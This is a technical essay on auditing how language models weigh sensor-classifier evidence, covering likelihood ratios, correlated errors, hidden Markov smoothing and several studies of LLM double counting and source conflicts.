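A value labelled a log-likelihood ratio may not be one. *Interpretable Multimodal Gesture Recognition for Drone and Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (Baek, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds up what it calls log-likelihood ratios from eight sensor streams, but its formula gives the log odds of each classifier's score. If a stream contains no information and its classifier spreads the score evenly over the 20 gestures, a true log-likelihood ratio would be zero, but the formula gives −2.9 for every gesture. The individual numbers therefore don't measure amounts of evidence. This need not hurt accuracy, because every gesture gets the same penalty and a further trained layer produces the final answer.

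Sound taggers add another problem because their labels name sounds, while the hypotheses are activities. They may also behave differently on new kinds of recordings, as YAMNet's developers warned about their model, which was trained only on YouTube audio. A confusion matrix built from the system's own clips deals with both problems and does not need calibrated scores. It counts how often each label appears during each activity, so it doesn't matter whether "Snort" means a pig or a hard breath. To use the scores as well, the auditor can split the label into bands, such as "Snort above 0.3" and "Snort below 0.3", and count each band separately.

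### The workout clip, worked through

"Snort" was the top label at three of the clip's nine time steps, and three captions mentioned breathing. The likelihoods here are invented. The prior odds are even, and the heavy breathing, counted once, favours workout 4 to 1. The result then depends on the three "Snort" steps.

| Assumption about "Snort" | Odds of pets to workout | Probability of pets |
|---|---|---|
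| Each step favours pets 3 to 1, independently | 3 × 3 × 3 ÷ 4 = 6.75 | 87% |
| The steps share one error and count once | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 | 43% |
| "Snort" is equally common in workouts | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 | 20% |

In natural logarithms, each "Snort" step adds 1.10 and the breathing subtracts 1.39. The independent case comes to 3.30 − 1.39 = 1.91, which converts back to odds of 6.75.

Gemini's answer is reasonable if the top row is right, but wrong if either of the other rows is right. The third row should be taken seriously because the captions and the "Snort" labels came from the same microphone. Two of the three captions that mention breathing cover time steps when "Snort" was the top label. The ratio for "Snort" should therefore measure how much more often the tagger gives that label with a pet than in a workout, when someone is breathing hard in both cases. If the tagger responds to hard breathing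 itself, this ratio could be close to 1.

The table also leaves out the six steps where "Snort" was not the top label. In the invented counts, another label leads in 87 of 90 workout steps but only 81 of 90 pets steps, so each of these six steps slightly favours workout. Including them as independent readings would lower the 87% to about 81%. The effect is small here, but an auditor who counts only the steps where a striking label appears will consistently overstate the case for the explanation that label supports.

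### Correcting for dependence

Between full independence and a single shared error, the auditor needs a way to count readings that partly repeat one another. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. For k readings whose errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the effective number is:

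effective number = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The readings count in full when ρ = 0 and as a single reading when ρ = 1. Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that a correlation of only 0.1 limits the effective number to about ten, whether there are 100 readings or 1,000. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its advertising pages. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, which by this formula makes the thirteen worth about 1.6 independent forecasters.

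At the same ρ of 0.6, the three "Snort" steps count as 3 ÷ 2.2, or 1.36, readings. Their combined ratio is 3 to the power 1.36, or 4.5. Dividing by 4 for the breathing gives odds of 1.12, so the probability of pets is about 53%.

The formula is exact when the errors are normally distributed and equally correlated. Here it is only an approximation, because "Snort" is either the top label or not, and neighbouring time steps probably share more error than distant ones. ρ here is the correlation that remains once the true activity is known. Two good classifiers will often agree because both are right, which is no reason to discount them. To estimate ρ, the auditor can measure how well a "Snort" at one step predicts another at a later step within the workout clips alone, then do the same for the pets clips.

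With enough clips, the auditor can do without ρ by finding the share of pets clips and the share of workout clips that contain three "Snort" steps, then taking the ratio of the two. These shares already reflect any dependence between the steps. But this method leaves ten clips to count instead of 90 time steps, and ten is rarely enough. A compromise is to learn a weight for each source from labelled data, as *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) does for measures of writing style. If two sources largely repeat each other, each will tend to get only part of the weight that one would get alone.

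Simpson and colleagues note that the version of their model that assumes independence performed as well as more demanding versions without that assumption. Ignoring dependence may often do little harm if the goal is only to pick the most likely answer, but it does more harm to the probability given to that answer. Trick and Rothkopf (2021), in *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation*, consider two classifiers that each give 60% to one class and 20% to each of two others. Treating them as independent raises the 60% to 82%, but if their correlation is 1, combining them should leave it at 60%. In simulations with highly correlated classifiers, the methods that assumed independence became so overconfident that they scored worse than either classifier alone on a measure that penalises confident errors. An auditor needs the probability to judge whether "strongly" was justified,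 so correcting for dependence is worthwhile.

### Activities that last

The clip shows one activity for its whole length, so a single pair of hypotheses is enough. Over a day of recordings the activity changes, but rarely from one time step to the next. A hidden Markov model uses this pattern by treating the true activity as a hidden state. It needs the probability that each activity produces each label, which the confusion matrix supplies, and the probability that one activity follows another. If an activity lasts 20 time steps on average, it has a 95% chance of continuing to the next step.

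The model repeats two operations at every time step:

predicted probability of activity j = sum over all activities i of [previous probability of i × chance of moving from i to j]

new probability of j ∝ predicted probability of j × probability of the current labels given j

The symbol ∝ means that the results need rescaling to add up to one. Suppose there are only two activities, washing dishes and running, each with a 95% chance of continuing, and the probability of washing dishes starts at 95%. A "running" label that favours running 5 to 1 lowers it to 66%. If the next label favours washing dishes 5 to 1, it returns to 90%. A backward pass can then use the later label to raise the earlier 66% to 88%. A single stray label therefore doesn't change which activity is more likely, though a sustained series of them would.

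The backward pass suits an audit, where the whole recording is available. If the language model had to answer in real time, the fair comparison is with the forward calculation alone, because neither uses later labels.

A standard hidden Markov model does not correct for shared errors, because it treats the labels at different time steps as independent once the activity is known. If a heater makes the tagger output "Snort" for a minute, the model treats the labels as 30 separate pieces of evidence for pets. The auditor can shrink each log ratio with the dependence formula or add a second hidden state for "a misleading noise is present", which can persist across time steps.

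### Missing readings

If a stream is missing for reasons unrelated to the activity, the auditor leaves it out. Its likelihood ratio is 1, and the logarithm of that ratio is 0, so the answer depends on the other streams. Filling the gap with the most common label would add evidence that nobody collected.

When a gap is related to the activity, "missing" gets its own column in the confusion matrix. McCarthy and colleagues describe an iPhone record that appears only when the phone detects a change of floor. Its absence makes driving more likely and walking upstairs less likely, so they kept missing values separate from zeros and chose a model that could use them. A long gap also needs the dependence correction, because someone who takes off a watch once, for ten minutes, leaves 300 empty two-second time steps.

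### Reporting a range

A single posterior hides how much depends on uncertain inputs. The auditor should repeat the calculation over the plausible values and report the spread. For the workout clip, with even prior odds and breathing still at 4 to 1 for workout, the probability of pets is:

| "Snort" favours pets by | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
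| 2 to 1 | 67% | 48% | 39% | 33% |
| 3 to 1 | 87% | 66% | 53% | 43% |
| 5 to 1 | 97% | 84% | 69% | 56% |

If the labelled data supported a ratio between 2 and 5 and a ρ of at least 0.3, the range would be 33% to 84%. That range would justify an explanation that left the activity open, but not the phrase "strongly indicates". The probability also depends on the prior. With a ratio of 3 and a ρ of 0.6, it is 27% if the prior odds are 3 to 1 against pets and 77% if they are 3 to 1 in favour.

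Resampling can produce the range for the likelihood ratios. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) recalculates its ratios on 100 simulated data sets and plots the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles. With real recordings, the auditor can bootstrap the labelled data by sampling people, each with all of their data, rather than single time steps, and rebuild the confusion matrix for each resample.

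### When there are too few labelled examples

Ten clips per activity would be too few. With invented counts of 9 and 3 out of 90, the usual 95% interval for the likelihood ratio runs from about 0.8 to 10.7, even if all the time steps are independent. That interval includes 1, so the data would not establish that "Snort" favours pets. Repetition increases the uncertainty. With three independent "Snort" steps, the same estimated ratio enters the calculation three times, and the probability of pets could be anywhere from 13% to over 99%. Narrowing the interval to a factor of 1.5 either way would take about 900 independent time steps per activity.

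Empty cells are another warning sign. If "Snort" never ranked first in a workout, the ratio would be infinite. Simpson and colleagues handle sparse data by starting each cell with a pseudo-count, a small number that represents prior knowledge. Here, adding 1 to every cell gives a ratio of 10, while adding 0.5 gives 19. When this choice nearly doubles the ratio, the result depends largely on the auditor's assumption. McCarthy and colleagues also cap extreme ratios where they have few data points.

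Even a large dataset can be misleading if the wearer differs from the people in it. Mohamady, Burchard and Van Laerhoven (2026), in *A Comparison of Fusion Techniques for Multi-Modal Human Activity Recognition*, tested a motion classifier on household activities. It scored 0.72 for right-handed participants and 0.54 for left-handed ones, where 1 is perfect. Only three of the 20 participants were left-handed, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a confusion matrix from right-handed people would probably overstate how much evidence the motion labels provide about a left-handed wearer.

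The best check is to calculate likelihood ratios for people who were not in the labelled data and score them. McCarthy and colleagues use the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

cost = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) when the first hypothesis is true + average of log₂(1 + LR) when the second is true]

A perfect system scores 0, and one that always outputs a ratio of 1 scores 1. Anything above 1 is worse than having no readings. The method scored below 1 for 167 of 171 pairs of activities, but when all 19 activities were put into one calculation, the equivalent score was 0.96, close to useless. Accuracy is a poor substitute for this check. A simple decision tree was right 83% of the time, but its average score was about 1.3 because its ratios were badly overconfident.

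If the labelled data fail these tests, the auditor should not present the reference posterior as a standard, but can still work backwards from the language model's claim. A 90% probability of pets in the workout clip means odds of 9 to 1. Since the breathing favours workout 4 to 1, the "Snort" labels together would have to favour pets 36 to 1. The auditor can then consider whether three labels from one microphone, for a sound that people also make, could plausibly be such strong evidence.

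## How models weigh repeated and accumulating evidence

The probability of pets in the workout clip ranges from 20% to 87%, depending on what we assume about the three "Snort" labels. A language model that reads those labels also gives them some weight, even if it never states a number. That weight is hard to measure with sensor recordings because the right probability is rarely known, so researchers have used artificial evidence for which they can calculate it.

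### Six reports from two sources

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) asked four recent models for the probability that a hidden yes-or-no state was "yes". Two sources each took one reading of the state and sent three reports of that reading. A source could misread the state, and a report could garble the reading. Each report on its own was right 65% of the time. The prompt listed the six reports, the source of each, the prior probability and all the error rates.

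The researchers kept the 65% fixed and varied where the errors arose. They measured dependence as δ, the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. When δ is 0, all the errors come from independent garbling, so three reports from one source are as informative as three from different sources. When δ is 1, all the errors come from the source misreading the state, so one misreading produces three identical errors. Similarly, when a microphone picks up one misleading noise, the labels from successive time steps can all repeat the same error.

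| δ | Source reads the state correctly | Report garbles the reading | Three agreeing reports are worth | Probability from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3.00 independent reports | 86% |
| 0.3 | 74.9% | 19.9% | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 68.8% | 10.1% | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1.00 | 65% |

The second row works as follows. Three "yes" reports can arise because the source read "yes" and nothing was garbled, or because it read "no" and all three reports were garbled. Adding the two routes gives:

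probability of three "yes" reports if the state is "yes" = 0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387

probability of three "yes" reports if the state is "no" = 0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ = 0.135

The likelihood ratio for the three reports together is 0.387 ÷ 0.135, or 2.87. A single report has a ratio of 0.65 ÷ 0.35, or 1.86, and 1.86 to the power 1.70 is 2.87. The three reports therefore provide as much evidence as 1.70 independent reports, and they raise a probability of 50% to 74%.

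The second report from the same source counts as 0.53 of an independent report, and the third counts as 0.18. Later reports mostly confirm what the source read, and that reading is right 74.9% of the time, so no number of agreeing reports from this source could raise a probability of 50% above 74.9%. The general dependence formula gives 1.88 and 1.36 for the two middle rows, which is slightly too high. If a source's reports split two to one, together they count as exactly one report for the majority side at every δ below 1.

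### How the models answered

Each model saw 2,976 sets of reports, 744 at each level of dependence. With no advice on how to weigh the reports, Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact probability for 2,974 sets and GPT-6.1 Sol for 2,975, so neither model was double counting.

The two cheaper models made opposite errors. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. Its weights were 3.91, 2.64, 2.18 and 2.91, and the correct weights were 3.00, 1.70, 1.27 and 1.00. At full dependence, the second and third reports add nothing, but Haiku counted them almost in full. Starting from even odds, a weight of 2.91 gives a probability of about 86%, when the right answer is 65%. GPT-6 Luna gave agreeing reports too little weight (0.67 and 0.78 at the two middle levels), and more than half of its answers repeated the prior. Both models' answers were scattered,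 so these weights are only rough summaries.

Opus and Sol ran with a reasoning stage and Haiku and Luna did not, so the comparison does not separate a model's ability from its chance to work through the sum. In a later run on 998 of the cases, the researchers told the models not to show their reasoning. Haiku's average output fell from 189 tokens to 15, and its exact answers fell from 375 to 75. A sensor system that prompts a model for only a number may lose accuracy in the same way.

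Two older open models overcounted more than Haiku. When three identical reports were fully dependent, Qwen2.5-32B gave them the weight of 3.4 independent reports, and Gemma 3 27B gave them the weight of 5.5.

### Why "count each source once" backfired

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. This rule is exact when δ is 1, but it discards real evidence when δ is lower. Suppose all six reports are "yes", the prior odds are even and the errors are independent. The exact probability is 98%, but counting one report per source gives 78%.

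The researchers scored each answer by its squared distance from the exact probability. The table shows how much adding the instruction changed the average score, so a positive number means the answers got worse.

| Model | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 and Sol | +0.044 | about +0.023 | about +0.012 | 0 |
| Haiku 5.5 | +0.0295 | +0.0066 | −0.0095 | −0.0302 |
| Luna | −0.0140 | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

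An increase of 0.044 from almost zero means a typical miss of about 21 percentage points. Opus and Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases with independent errors, even though the prompt also included the information that made the instruction inappropriate. Their answers without the instruction were already correct, so an inexact rule could only make them worse. Haiku had been overcounting, and the instruction helped it when the reports were dependent enough.

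Luna improved at δ = 0 without really following the rule. Its answer matched the rule's output in 165 of the 744 cases, and in 164 of those that output was also the prior. The instruction mostly made Luna repeat the prior less often, which happened to bring its answers closer to the truth. Checking whether a model follows an instruction about evidence is therefore a poor way to tell whether the instruction helps.

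Other wordings would do less harm. When reports are independent, the error is 0.019 if the majority of each source's three reports is counted once, compared with 0.045 for the earliest-report rule. Shao and colleagues also tried a general note that warned the models against both overcounting and undercounting. It did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it improved Haiku's score at full dependence by only 0.003, a tenth of the strict rule's improvement.

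### One record or four

An engineer who builds a sensor prompt decides how many rows one event fills. Six seconds of clattering dishes could fill one row, three rows, or many more if the windows overlap heavily. If a model gives weight to each row, the engineer's choice changes the answer.

*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested this effect with written evidence on disputed questions. Four small open models received the same 160 words from one document, in the same order, either as one record or as four records of 40 words each. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record caused the opposite error, lowering their influence by 9 to 32 points.

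Part of this effect came from the headers and labels around the text, since four records have more of them than one. In another version of the experiment, every prompt had six slots and the same total length, and only the number of slots holding the text changed. The effect shrank to between 0.6 and 13.3 points but kept the same direction in all 16 comparisons.

The effect sometimes reversed with new material. For invented product reviews, splitting one source into four records raised its influence on three of the models by 10 to 27 points but lowered it by 4 points on Mistral-7B. On Qwen3-8B, merging four independent sources reduced their influence by 41 points when they were presented in one order and increased it by 50 points in the other. A correction tuned on one model and one layout could easily fail on another.

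Shao and colleagues found much less sensitivity to layout. Grouping the six reports under source headings instead of listing them in order of arrival changed the four models' average error by less than 0.002. But they kept every report on its own line in both layouts, used mostly stronger models and stated the dependence in the prompt. Nobody appears to have run either test on rows of classifier labels. An auditor could easily do so by merging consecutive identical labels into one row with a duration, then checking whether the model's confidence changes.

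### Evidence that arrives step by step

A model that monitors a live stream must revise its answer as each reading arrives. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tracked this process in seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model saw up to 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and gave the probability that the next flip would be heads. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the exact answer is:

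probability of heads = (1 + heads so far) ÷ (2 + flips so far)

All the models tended to move their estimates in the right direction. The smaller ones often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. The prompt included running totals of heads and tails, so the errors were mostly in using the counts, not in keeping them.

The size of each update also depended on how many flips each message contained. Qwen 2.5 3B missed the exact answer by an average of 26 percentage points with one flip per message, 15 points with ten and 18 points with all 100 in one message. These differences were smaller in larger models.

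In a second task, the models read a person's film ratings, worked out which of four types of viewer the person was, and predicted their rating for another film. The researchers measured how far each model's probabilities were from the exactly calculated ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the distance for viewer type fell from 61 to 45, but the distance for the predicted rating rose from 28 to 53. Some gap was unavoidable because the exact calculation used more detailed rating data than the models received, but this was true for every model. A system that is good at recognising what someone is doing may still give poor probabilities for related predictions, such as whether their next heart-rate reading will be abnormal.

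Models can also update too little late in a long sequence. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had models play a repeated game against an opponent of one of two types. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations to estimate which type it favoured after each round. In Llama 3.1 70B, the estimated changes in belief were about the right size in early rounds and too small later. The opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest to recover from the activations, and the middle moves were the hardest. The middle moves may have had less influence on the model's belief, but this result does not prove it. An auditor could test for such an effect in sensor data by moving the same reading to different time steps.

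### Evidence against a first answer

The largest measured departure from exact updating occurs when evidence contradicts an answer the model has already given. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (July 2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 12B two-option questions about the latitude of cities. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, along with the adviser's accuracy. Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as an ideal observer's would have when the advice opposed its first answer, and 1.10 times as far when the advice agreed.

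Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Under Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 63%. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to 37%, and the model would change its answer.

Those ratios come from runs in which the researchers hid Gemma's first answer from it. When Gemma could see that answer, it became more confident in it and changed its mind after opposing advice 39% of the time, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. After the researchers corrected for this boost in confidence, Gemma still overreacted to opposing advice by a factor of 2.0. They also found overreaction in GPT-4o. These models are now old, and advice about cities is unlike a motion label. Still, the result suggests testing whether a sensor model is less likely to revise an early interpretation, such as "there is an animal in the room", once it has written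 it down.

The errors in these studies differ in direction, so an auditor cannot correct them with a single adjustment such as halving every stated confidence. Training might work better. Samanta and colleagues describe a study by Qiu, Sha and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2026) in which further training on the behaviour of a Bayesian assistant improved models' recommendations over a series of interactions. But Qiu and colleagues mainly measured how often the trained models agreed with the assistant's choices. Two systems can recommend the same film, one with 55% confidence and the other with 95%, so agreement on choices is weak evidence that a model weighs each observation correctly.

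### When nobody states the reliability

Many of these experiments give the model facts that a sensor prompt usually lacks, such as how reliable a report or an adviser is. In the workout example, the prompt gave Gemini only a general warning that classifiers make mistakes.

To make the task slightly more realistic, Shao and colleagues withheld δ and the two error rates behind it on 998 of their report sets and described the dependence in words, using one of four ordered levels. Opus's exact answers fell from 998 to 319 and Sol's from 998 to 435. These counts exaggerate the decline, because the standard still used numbers that the models no longer had, and an answer one percentage point off counted as a miss. At δ = 0.3, Opus treated three agreeing reports as 1.86 independent ones instead of 1.70, which changes the answer by about two percentage points when starting from even odds. The run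 was exploratory and took place at a later date, with Opus running through a different service. The models still received the prior, the 65% reliability and the source of each report.

With less help, models can make much larger errors. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested models on false reports about invented people, with "unsure" as a possible answer. The small model phi4 answered "true" 33% of the time after one report and 96% after three identical copies. For Gemini Pro, the share rose from 11% to 59%, and it reached 100% when the three reports were worded differently. Adding a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story did not significantly change phi4's answers. The note affected Gemini Flash's answers when the reports were identical, but not when their wording differed.

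Better reasoning cannot recover all of the missing information. Liu and colleagues prove that if two situations produce the same text but differ in which records share a source, no fixed rule that uses only the text can be right about both. For example, three "Snort" rows could come from one rattling heater or from three separate breaths. If the rows are the same in both cases, a model can at best estimate how common each situation is, and it would need labelled recordings or someone who knows the device to do that.

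Opus and Sol's near-perfect scores show that a model can combine evidence correctly when it receives the reliability and dependence as numbers, so the arithmetic need not be the weak point. But the scores are not evidence that the same model can estimate those numbers from a list of labels. Haiku's failure is more informative. It overcounted dependent reports even when the prompt included the exact dependence, so there is little reason to trust it, with the same settings, on a stream where nobody has measured the dependence.

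For a real stream, an auditor can test an instruction about repeated labels without knowing the dependence. The test needs clips whose true activity is known, and it relies on an identity that Shao and colleagues use:

expected squared error = b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

Here q is the model's probability that the activity is, for example, playing with pets, b is the exact probability given the readings, and the error is the distance between q and the truth, coded as 1 or 0. The auditor runs every clip with and without the instruction. The term b(1 − b) is the same in both runs, so it cancels, and the difference in average squared error estimates how much closer to b the instruction brought the model. Single outcomes are noisy, so this test needs more clips than one with known probabilities. The auditor should repeat it whenever the model, the prompt or the window length changes, since each can change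 how much weight the model gives a repeated label.

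## Which source the model follows when sources disagree

At the second time step in the kitchen example, the sound labels suggested dishes, but the motion label was "running". A language model given conflicting labels can follow either source or try to explain both. Its choice depends partly on the evidence and partly on unrelated biases, such as favouring whatever comes last in the prompt.

Bayes' rule gives the standard for a good choice. Suppose the sound tagger picks the right one of two activities 85% of the time and the motion classifier 55% of the time. If their errors are independent and the prior odds are even, then whenever they disagree, the odds for the sound tagger's answer are:

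(0.85 ÷ 0.15) ÷ (0.55 ÷ 0.45) = 4.6 to 1, or 82%

The model should therefore choose the sound tagger's answer every time, with about 82% confidence. If it followed the sound tagger in 82% of conflicts and the motion classifier in the rest, it would be right only about 71% of the time.

### Measuring a preference

The basic test uses pairs of sources that support different answers, exactly one of which is right. Each source should be right in half of the cases, because otherwise a model that always follows one source could look like a good judge of evidence. Each source should also come first in half of the cases. These are invented results for a model that receives a row of numbers and a sentence:

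| Correct source | Accuracy when it comes first | Accuracy when it comes last |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Text | 10% | 40% |

The average accuracy is 50%, as we should expect if nothing in the prompt indicates which source is right. But the model follows the numbers in 75% of cases and the later source in 65%. The 10% in the bottom row is far below chance, so it reflects a strong preference for the other source.

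These percentages mean little until the auditor has tested the model on each source alone, because following the text is sensible if the model cannot answer from the numbers. A run with only the question and the answer options is also useful because it shows what the model answers by default.

When two sources report amounts, an auditor can make their values differ slightly and calculate the weight the model gives each source from where its answer falls between them. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) applied this method to images and text. All six models gave the image more weight when an ideal observer would, but between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the range stated in the text. An average weight of 0.3 on the image often meant that the model copied the text on most trials and read the image on the others, which an auditor can detect by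 checking the individual answers as well as the average.

### Numbers against a written summary

*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) tests models with an invented risk score between 0 and 1. Each series has 16 readings, one per minute, and drifts up or down with some random noise. The model must predict whether the next value will be above or below 0.5. That value is always at least 0.35 away from the threshold, so the right answer is clear to anyone with the right data.

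Software also turns each series into a short summary that describes its level and trend without figures. To create a conflict, the software writes the summary from a second series with the opposite outcome. In one printed example, readings from 14:02 to 14:09 rise from 0.74 to 0.96, while the summary describes low risk from 14:26 to 14:33. The question is about 14:34, so the summary is the better guide.

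The researchers tested seven small open models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters: four from the Qwen3 family, plus Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. Each setting had 2,000 cases, half high-risk and half low-risk, and the researchers averaged the results over three runs. They present the accuracies in a bar chart and describe them mostly in words.

| Type of conflict | What marks the correct source | What the models did |
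|---|---|---|
| Format | Nothing | Qwen3 favoured numbers, Llama and Mistral relied more on text, and Gemma was the most balanced |
| Recency | It covers a later period | Most models followed the newer source fairly consistently |
| Reliability | The other source has a note about corrupted data, or half its values are missing | Accuracy fell further than in the recency conflicts for most models |
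| Tool forecast | It describes the observations, which the forecast contradicts | Accuracy fell furthest, often to nearly zero for Qwen3 and Gemma when the observations came first |

Accuracy was very high when the models were given only one source and it was correct, although Llama and Mistral were slightly weaker on numbers. The models could therefore read both sources, so their answers when the sources conflicted mostly showed which one they followed.

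In all four settings, accuracy was generally higher when the correct source came last. Numbers had a strong influence in either position, but text had much more influence at the end of the prompt.

However, not all four settings measure errors. In the format conflicts, both sources cover the same period and the prompt includes no reason to prefer either, so no reader could do well both when the text was correct and when the numbers were. Some larger Qwen3 models scored below 50% when the text was correct because they tended to follow the numbers, which also explains their high scores when the numbers were correct.

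The reliability setting only partly tests judgement, because deleting half of a series does not make the other half wrong. In one printed example, the surviving readings are 0.36, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.16, which still point clearly to low risk. The researchers had made "high" the right answer, but a careful reader could reasonably have chosen "low". The written note about corrupted data is a fairer test, though it omits how much of the summary is wrong. Part of the difference between the recency and reliability results may therefore come from the strength of the two cues rather than how well the models used them.

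The forecast conflicts are much better evidence of a real fault. According to the prompt, the forecasting tool had analysed the same observations the model received. Its wrong forecasts usually implied a jump of more than 0.4 in one minute, in a series that rarely moves by more than 0.15. But the forecast was the easiest evidence to use, because it was a single number for the exact time in the question. In a sensor system, a classifier's final-sounding label, such as "fall detected", could likewise be easier to use than the readings behind it.

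Llama and Mistral were much less affected by the wrong forecasts. This could be better judgement, but both models also relied less on numbers in the format conflicts, so they may have given the forecasts less weight simply because forecasts are numbers.

Small changes to the prompt also affected the results. Carletti and colleagues varied which letter stood for "high" and which option came first. This changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy by about 1 percentage point with one source in the prompt, but by an average of 20 points with two conflicting sources. Qwen3-14B's accuracy changed less, by 5 or 6 points. An auditor who uses only one arrangement of the options could mistake a model's bias toward a letter for a bias toward a sensor.

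The models chose an answer letter without writing any reasoning first, and current frontier models are far more capable than the ones tested. The results are a reason to test a system for these habits, but they do not predict how strong the habits will be.

### A motion sensor against its wearer

In *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026) tested a conflict that could arise with any wearable device. The motion data indicate that someone is walking, but the person says they are sitting at a desk. The researchers call it "authority inversion" when a model systematically follows the user even though the sensor is right.

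The paper tested four open models, with between 4 billion and 35 billion parameters, on 252 written conflicts, each with four possible answers. In every conflict, the sensor was right and the user was wrong. In 144 of them, the evidence was a list of 14 motion features, with entries such as a mean body acceleration of 0.2801. These values came from statistical distributions, not from people wearing devices. The paper's main result is based on running these 144 conflicts on all four models, a total of 576 trials.

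The table gives the range across the four models.

| Sensor evidence | Followed the sensor | Followed the user | Chose neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion features | 0–1.6% | 90.0–100% | 0–8.8% |
| Smart-home event log | 8.3–37.5% | 62.5–91.7% | 0–6.2% |
| Health indicators with a personal baseline | 5.0–55.0% | 0–15.0% | 30.0–83.3% |

The paper's text gives 88.8% as the lowest rate of following the user on motion features, but its results table gives 90.0%. The 88.8 appears to be the difference between how often Llama followed the user (90.0%) and how often it followed the sensor (1.3%).

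The health results show a recovery for the two Qwen3 models, which followed the sensor in more than half of the cases when they received labelled values such as a resting heart rate of 95 against a baseline of 65. GLM-4 and Llama also stopped following the user, but they followed the sensor in only 25.0% and 5.0% of cases, respectively, and usually chose an answer that neither source supported.

### Two measures of influence inside the model

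Zhang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. While processing a prompt, a model represents its current state as a list of several thousand numbers. Adding a source to the prompt changes this list, but most changes have no effect on the choice between A, B, C and D. The Context Integration Ratio measures how much of the change matters:

ratio = size of the part that can affect the answer ÷ size of the whole change

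For a model that uses 4,096 numbers, a random change would have a ratio of about 0.03. The ratios were between 0.027 and 0.080 for motion features, and between 0.066 and 0.165 for users' claims. The researchers describe the ratios for motion features as close to random. This is accurate for Llama, but the other three models' ratios were about 1.4 to 2.4 times the random level for their size.

The second measure, the Authority Alignment Index, also takes account of direction. It compares how strongly the sensor data push the model towards the sensor's answer with how strongly the claim pushes it towards the user's answer:

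index = (sensor push − user push) ÷ (|sensor push| + |user push|)

A score of +1 means only the sensor has influence, and −1 means only the user does. The average over the 576 motion trials was −0.805.

Neither measure can replace checking which source the model's answers follow. On the health conflicts, Qwen3-4B had an index of −0.22, which suggests that the user had more influence, yet it followed the sensor in 55% of cases and the user in 15%. On the smart-home conflicts, the 35-billion-parameter model had a slightly positive index but followed the user more often. These mismatches can occur because the index measures each source separately, so it leaves out the model's default preference and any effect of reading the two sources together.

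### Could the models read the sensor at all?

Following the user over the sensor data is misplaced trust only if the model could have used the data. The researchers report accuracy with sensor data alone for two models, which were right between 28.6% and 40.5% of the time. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

These figures cover all 252 cases, including the easier health indicators. A model that guessed on the 144 motion-feature cases and got 36 right would still reach 40.5% overall if it got 61% of the remaining cases right. The published results are therefore consistent with models that could not read the motion features at all. A person given 14 unexplained numbers and a plain statement that the wearer is sitting down would probably follow the statement.

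Zhang and colleagues partly accept this reading, calling the result an encoding limitation rather than a judgement about credibility. They point out that Llama, which had no training to follow instructions or please users, still followed the user's claim in about 90% of the motion conflicts. This is good evidence that flattery is not the whole explanation. But "trusting users over sensors" is a misleading description of the motion results, because the models may have been able to use only the user's claim.

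The researchers' repair, Geometric Authority Calibration, runs the model twice, once with both sources and once with only the question and options. It then blends the internal states from the two runs in the late layers of the network, where the user's claim has the most influence. At the published setting, the blend comes mostly from the run without the sources.

The intervention raised accuracy on the motion conflicts from 0–1.6% to 21.9–27.5%, which is about the level of guessing. Guessing would get 36 of the 144 cases right, while Qwen3-4B got 37 and Llama got 32. With the intervention, Llama's accuracy was 21.9–25.0% on every dataset, including the health one.

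The simplest explanation is that the intervention removed the user's claim and left the model close to its default guesses. Nothing in the method makes the sensor data easier to read. When the model was given only sensor data, the intervention lowered overall accuracy to between 23.0% and 29.0%, so it probably suppressed some useful sensor evidence along with the claims.

In a separate experiment with a higher success rate, the researchers pushed the model's internal state directly towards the sensor's answer, which reversed 80.2% of the model's wrong choices. Random pushes of the same size reversed none, which shows that the researchers had found the directions that control the answer. However, calculating the push requires knowing the right answer, so this method could not correct a live system.

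### Why numbers win in one study and lose in the other

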